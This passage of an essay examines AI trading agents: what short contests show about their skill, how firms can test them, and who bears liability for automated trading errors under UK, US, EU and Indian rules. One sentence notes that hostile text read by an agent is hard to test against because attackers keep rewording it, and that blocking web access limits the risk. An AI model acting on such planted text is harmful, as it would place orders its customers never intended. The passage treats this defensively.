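The contest was far too short to show skill. Over 17 days, a strategy needs an annualized Sharpe ratio of more than 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. The six returns averaged −28%, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If only luck had separated the six models, the best would typically have gained about 16%, not far below Qwen's 22%. Each model also had only one account, so a second run might have produced a different ranking.

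The losses are more informative than the win, because losing 60% in 17 days is enough to show that an account is taking too much risk, even without a longer record. A borrowing limit set outside the model would have prevented much of the damage, whether or not the forecasts were any good.

In a second season, from late November to early December 2025, the models traded US shares. A version of Grok that xAI had not yet released made about 12% and was the only model to profit overall. An earlier Grok had lost almost half its money a few weeks before. The new model may have been better, but two weeks of trading is too little to rule out luck or the change of market as the explanation.

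Researchers have also run live tests with pretend money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 trading days on US shares and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models with higher scores on a general ranking of chatbots did not reliably trade better. *AI-Trader* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on US shares, Chinese shares and crypto, and most had poor returns and weak risk control. The models earned excess returns more easily in highly liquid markets, which fits Ross Dawson's liquidity condition. But a strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in 50 trading days, so neither ranking is much help in deciding which model to trust with money.

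All these models are now about a year old, and current ones are much more capable. The older models' losses are therefore weak evidence that today's agents would lose money, although better reasoning doesn't prove that today's agents would beat the market.

### How to get a useful answer sooner

An agent that makes three independent trades a day makes about 750 a year. If its forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with outcomes, its skill ratio is 1.4, and it would typically need about two years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

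A firm can shorten the wait by having the agent forecast 500 shares every day without trading most of them. Many of these forecasts will succeed or fail together. If they are worth 20 independent bets a day, the firm gets 5,000 a year, and the same forecasting skill would typically show up in about four months. The firm should store each forecast with its date and the exact version of the model, so that nobody can quietly drop the failures. This method would test only the forecasts, so the firm would still need to place real orders to learn what the trades cost.

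### What professional traders expect

The traders in St. Clair's November 2026 article for Risk.net expect to keep their jobs for now, and their case is stronger in some markets than in others. A relationship helps a trader sell a large block of bonds to one trusted dealer, but it does little for an order of 39 shares on an exchange.

In The Trade's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress*, Karim Awenat, a head of trading at the fund manager Invesco, argues that automation has already gone too far at investment firms. Awenat accepts that it prevents careless errors, but says firms have used it to hire fewer people and give their staff more work. Overworked traders have less time to notice that an agent is behaving oddly.

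By contrast, *AI could shrink trader roles*, also from Risk.net, reports that market heads at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm see hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading as suitable for AI. It raises the possibility of replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Whether one risk manager is enough depends on how often the agents need help. If each agent needs help five times an hour, the manager has 90 seconds for each request and no time for other work.

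Supporters of wider autonomy want people to supervise the system instead of its individual trades. An article from CFA Institute argues that once an agent can act by itself, the important human decision is how to set its limits and when it must ask a person. Market makers already have to work this way. The argument is weaker for an agent that makes three trades a day, since a person could easily check them all.

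Another article from CFA Institute describes a system of about 50 agents that works like an investment committee. The agents propose portfolios, criticise each other's work and vote, all within a written investment policy. One agent compares past forecasts with actual returns and rewrites the others' code and instructions.

The votes may be much less informative than they appear. If the agents use the same model and read the same news, their errors will be similar. With an average correlation of 0.6 between any two agents' errors, 50 agents provide less information than two independent ones. The rewriting also makes the system harder to test, because every change produces a new system with no track record. A fund could run an unchanged copy alongside it with simulated money to see whether the changes help.

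People who sell to this market make bolder forecasts. Alex Svanevik, chief executive of the blockchain data company Nansen, expects trading through agents to be normal by 2028 (Ang, 2026, *Who's trading your crypto?*). He could be right even if the agents have no skill, since customers may find it easier to type an instruction than to fill in an order form.

### Whether agents change the conditions for automation

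Agents change the condition about data the most. Older models needed tables of numbers, while a language model can read a loan agreement, a court ruling or a founder's business plan. This makes AI more useful for research in private markets and on thinly traded bonds, where much of the information is in documents. The agent has more information about each case, but there are still few outcomes, such as defaults, to learn from or to test its judgement against.

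The other conditions change less. Founders still choose their investors, some markets are still thin, and an agent's written reasons may not describe what determined its choice.

Language-model agents may be slow enough for a person to approve their trades. An agent that spends a minute reading before each trade is far slower than a market maker's program, so a person can often check its order before the price moves much. A $50 share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves by about 11 cents in five minutes. A five-minute delay is therefore acceptable for an investor who plans to hold the share for a year, but not for a strategy designed to earn five cents per share.

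Agents are also much easier to test for reliability than for skill. Suppose a customer wants an agent to keep 20% of a portfolio in one fund and 80% in another. Every order has a correct answer, so the firm can check 3,000 practice orders in a day. If none contains a mistake, the true error rate is probably below 0.1%. The firm has a good reason to let the agent place such orders by itself, within fixed limits. It has no comparable evidence for an agent that chooses which shares to buy.

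Even the practice orders would not show how the agent handles hostile text, because an attacker can keep trying new wording after the test ends. An agent that only rebalances two funds does not need to read the open web, so the firm can remove most of this risk by blocking its access.

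## Who must answer for an automated decision

Even an agent that only rebalances two funds will eventually get an order wrong, and someone will have to bear the loss. The agent can't, because AI has no legal personality in English law, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains. Any claim has to be against a person or a company. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers. According to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), the tribunal found the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

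Financial law usually assigns responsibility in advance to a firm, and sometimes also to a named manager. It seldom requires a person to approve each trade. Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6, for example, require automatic limits on orders but let the program trade by itself within those limits.

### One mistaken purchase

Suppose the customer who wanted $2,000 of the manufacturer's shares has $150,000 in the account. The agent treats the dollar amount as a number of shares and buys 2,000 shares at $50.20. By the next afternoon the price has fallen to $45.20, and the customer sells and loses $10,000. The 39 shares the agent should have bought would have lost $195, so the mistake caused the other $9,805.

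If an investment adviser ran the agent for the customer, the adviser is the obvious target for a claim. The customer could argue that a competent adviser would have tested the agent and capped its orders. Saying that another company wrote the software would be a weak defence. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) notes that customers may still hold a manager accountable for a system it bought or licensed. The adviser could then try to recover any compensation it paid from the supplier, if their contract allows it.

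If the customer connected the agent to a broker directly, there is no adviser to sue. The customer could argue that the broker should have blocked such an unusual order, but the account had enough cash and the price was normal. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for such losses, and the lawmakers who wrote to the SEC asked whether terms like these can reduce a broker's legal duties. A court may never answer that question, because American brokers usually require customers to take disputes to arbitration. Arbitrators seldom explain their decisions, so one customer's win may not help others with similar claims.

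The software supplier made the mistake possible, but its contract probably limits what it owes. A customer who pays $20 a month under a limit of one year's fees can recover at most $240, unless a court finds the limit unfair. A customer without a contract would have to prove negligence, which is difficult because English courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for them.

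The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI liability on 7 July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes and thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses. The company that built the trading product around the model is more exposed to liability. The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on crypto and smart contracts.

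The customer may also have to bear part of the loss. Suppose the broker's alert arrived while the share was still at $50. Selling at once would have limited the loss to $400, so a court could decide that the customer's delay caused most of the other $9,600. One example the taskforce gives of fault that could reduce damages is failing to step in when errors first appear.

The customer also has to prove what went wrong, and the supplier may hold the only records. A&O Shearman reports that English courts can draw inferences against a defendant whose missing records caused the uncertainty. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that, in some cases, the customer may only have to show that the defendant's conduct contributed materially to the damage. This should make suppliers more willing to keep logs.

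Undoing the purchase would be harder than claiming compensation. In *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case, programs had made crypto trades at roughly 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that they were a mistake. The judge looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, and the exchange lost. Simmons & Simmons note that the judge called the program "largely deterministic", so a court could reach a different result for a system that learns.

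If the agent had bought the right number of shares and the price had fallen anyway, the customer would probably have no claim against anyone. Even a useful forecasting model is often wrong, so a loss alone is weak evidence that the people who ran it were careless.

### American advisers and brokers

An investment adviser in the United States has a fiduciary duty to serve its client's best interest and not put its own first. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that automated advisers owe this duty too. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice that fits the client's goals, and to keep monitoring for as long as the relationship calls for it. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to remove conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. A contract can narrow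 the service, but the client can't waive the whole fiduciary duty.

The duty applies to the settings people choose as well as to individual trades. Charles Schwab's automated service kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which earned money for Schwab's bank. The SEC alleged that Schwab's analysis showed this would reduce most clients' returns in most market conditions, and that Schwab hadn't told them. Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. Having a person approve each purchase would not have fixed the problem, because every purchase followed the settings Schwab had chosen.

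Misra (2026) argues in *5 acute AI compliance risks advisors face* that adding human oversight is often the answer to advisers' legal risks. Shaw (2026) writes in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on what that oversight should be.

FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, requires them under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" and tailored to their business. FINRA's *GenAI* confirms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's share-trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The regulator can therefore question a named person about an algorithm that nobody supervises trade by trade.

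FINRA's guidance on agents is still general. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert, 27 January 2026) lists trade execution agents among the types that brokers are exploring. The risks listed include agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. Ruppert adds that the document creates no new requirements. In December, FINRA called for tighter controls on AI in its oversight report for 2027, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

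An American broker can let an AI agent trade without approval, but the broker can't be sure beforehand that its supervision is good enough. It may find out only when an examiner visits or a customer loses money.

### American bank guidance that leaves out agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends testing a model before its first use, monitoring its results and having independent experts challenge it. Those experts need enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error evidently lacked that kind of standing.

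The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Suppose a bank has three programs that trade the same share. One splits orders into equal pieces by a fixed rule, one forecasts prices with a neural network, and one is a language-model agent that reads the news. The guidance covers the neural network but not the agent, even though the agent's behaviour is probably the hardest to predict. It probably doesn't cover the order splitter either, because simple rule-based software doesn't count as a model.

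Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, stresses that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to agents despite the exclusion. But banks have less guidance on how much testing an agent needs. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, promised a request for information on these systems "in the near future". In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

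### Senior managers and customers in Britain

British law goes further in naming individuals. Each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, provided it can show they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have taken.

In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The move failed and locked many customers out. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. The case did not involve investing, but it should worry managers at the many British firms that rely mainly on their AI suppliers' assurances.

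Firms that serve ordinary customers must also follow the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023. They have to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help them pursue their financial goals. A broker that knows agents sometimes confuse dollars with shares would struggle to argue that the resulting loss was unforeseeable. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation.

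The FCA applied these rules to agents on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they build a system or buy it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks as they arise, including when markets are under stress. They also need to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A firm should be able to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do and how the customer can get help.

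The FCA doesn't require a person to approve every transaction. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes both approving each transaction and letting an agent act within preset limits.

### When a technology company needs authorisation

The FCA warned that AI agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). A company can't avoid the rules by calling itself a technology provider. Whether they apply depends on what its product does, which can change with an update.

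Suppose an app shows a manufacturer's latest results, which usually needs no authorisation. If its developer adds a feature that tells a customer the shares would suit them, that may count as financial advice. Sending the customer's order to a broker may count as arranging a deal, and if the app chooses the shares itself, the developer may be managing investments. Each update might take a few weeks to write, but authorisation can take months, so the developer should check the rules before starting each feature.

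### What the European Union covers

In the European Union, a firm that gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio must first check that its choices suit the client. It must ask about the client's knowledge, experience, finances, goals, tolerance for risk, and how much they could afford to lose. Under a 2017 EU regulation, using an automated system to make a recommendation or a decision to trade doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for this check.

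Whether a firm must check that an investment suits the customer depends on who chooses it. If a customer orders an ordinary listed share on their own initiative, the broker generally doesn't have to check. If they tell a firm's agent to "grow my savings" and the agent picks the shares, the firm is probably managing a portfolio and has to do the full check. Having the customer approve each order wouldn't replace it, because a retired customer who needs the money next year might approve 20 sensible-looking purchases and still end up with far too much in shares.

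The EU's AI Act applies its strictest general duties to AI uses on a high-risk list, which doesn't include choosing shares, managing portfolios or algorithmic trading. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness and setting the price of their life and health insurance. A model that decides whether someone may borrow money to invest could therefore be high-risk.

A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

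Even for high-risk systems, the Act generally requires that people can monitor, override and stop the AI, which puts them on the loop. The one unusual case is a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other parts of the Act still apply to investment products. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

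### India's rules for customers' algorithms

India has addressed customers' own trading programs more directly. In February 2025, its markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued rules for algorithms that individuals connect to their brokers, and it later set April 2026 as the date for full application. Under the rules, the broker is the principal and the algorithm's supplier is its agent, which means the supplier legally acts on the broker's behalf. The broker must also handle customers' complaints, so an Indian customer in the case of the mistaken purchase could start by complaining to the broker.

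SEBI requires exchanges to approve the algorithms and label their orders, so that someone can trace a faulty order to the program that sent it. Customers who write their own programs need to register them only if they send orders faster than a set rate. If users cannot see how an algorithm works, its supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes.

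This fits a program with fixed rules better than a language model. The company that runs an agent's model may update it without telling the supplier, and nobody can say exactly which "logic" has changed. The rules also don't cover whether the algorithm makes money, so a customer could mistake an approved algorithm for a profitable one.

### The Tyndaris dispute

A London case might have settled how closely a manager must supervise an AI when the client wants no human intervention. In 2017, Samathur Li Kin-kan, the son of a Hong Kong property billionaire, met Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris was about to offer a fund run entirely by AI. The system, K1, would read news and social media, gauge investors' mood and trade US share futures. Li's company wanted humans kept out of the trading so that emotion and bias couldn't affect it.

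According to Financial Advisor's *Who to take to court when a robot loses your fortune*, Costa showed Li simulations with double-digit returns. Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it Li's own money and the rest borrowed through Citigroup. Trading began in December 2017. On 14 February 2018, US inflation came in higher than expected and the market moved against the fund, triggering an instruction to close the position after a 1.4% fall. The fund lost $20.5 million, less than 1% of the total but about 8% of Li's own money. Share prices recovered within hours, and Li pulled out that month.

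Tyndaris sued for $3 million in unpaid fees. Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reported that Li's company countersued for $23 million, alleging that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

The two sides disagreed about whether a machine had made the decision that lost the money. Li claimed that K1 was supposed to set the selling threshold by itself each day, while Costa said people were always going to set it. Mattes, from K1's developer 42.cx, told Financial Advisor that K1 wasn't designed to set such thresholds and only produced signals about market sentiment. If Mattes was right, a fund sold as fully automated depended on people to set its selling threshold.

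The parties settled in May 2020, before the trial, so the court never decided whether Tyndaris had misdescribed K1, tested it properly or acted as a prudent manager, or how much human intervention was appropriate. If Tyndaris's staff had overruled K1 and lost money, Li could have complained that they had broken the promise to leave it alone. Managers can avoid some of this trouble by writing down, before they take any money, which decisions the system makes, which ones people make and when people may step in.

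### Approval or accountability

Lawmakers could require a person to approve automated investment decisions, or let firms choose their own controls and penalise them when those controls are poor.

Human approval comes before the loss, an advantage that matters most when the firm couldn't pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with $3 million runs a program that has a 10% chance of costing its clients $50 million. Human approval would cost $1 million and halve that chance. It would save the clients $2.5 million on average, so it is worthwhile. But the firm can lose only its $3 million, so approval saves it just $150,000, and it will prefer to take the risk. The threat of a lawsuit won't change that, although compulsory insurance or a higher capital requirement might.

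According to A&O Shearman's summary of the taskforce's statement, a professional who fails to put a human in the loop to oversee an AI's output is likely to be negligent. This also seems to favour human approval, but the standard depends on what competent members of the profession do, and competent market makers don't approve each order. Good limits and monitoring would probably be enough for them.

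The main weakness of mandatory approval is that reviewers may not catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. He also warned that the policies can make a faulty system look safe. They weren't about investing, but the German savings bank's advisers didn't measurably improve its AI's advice either.

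Approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A junior trader who has five seconds to approve each order is in that position, because managers chose the system and set the pace.

Holding managers accountable for automated decisions puts pressure on people who know more than lawmakers about which controls would work. Managers can also use those controls when decisions happen too fast for a person to approve each one. A manager who could be fined personally has a reason to pay for tests that customers will never see.

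Investment results are a poor measure of a manager's care, because a reckless fund can be lucky for years. Regulators therefore mostly ask whether the firm took reasonable steps, and they may ask only after something has gone wrong. Accountability also fails when nobody can trace the harm to one firm, as when a hundred funds sell the same share at once. It fails too when the people harmed have no legal claim, as may happen to tenants after their building is sold.

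Accountability is the better general rule, because it can apply to every kind of investment. Mandatory approval makes sense as an addition for purchases that are large, slow and hard to reverse, especially if the firm couldn't cover the loss. The law should then require the firm to show that its reviewers catch planted errors, and should keep the firm liable after they approve a purchase. Otherwise, the firm could easily use approval to shift the blame to an employee.
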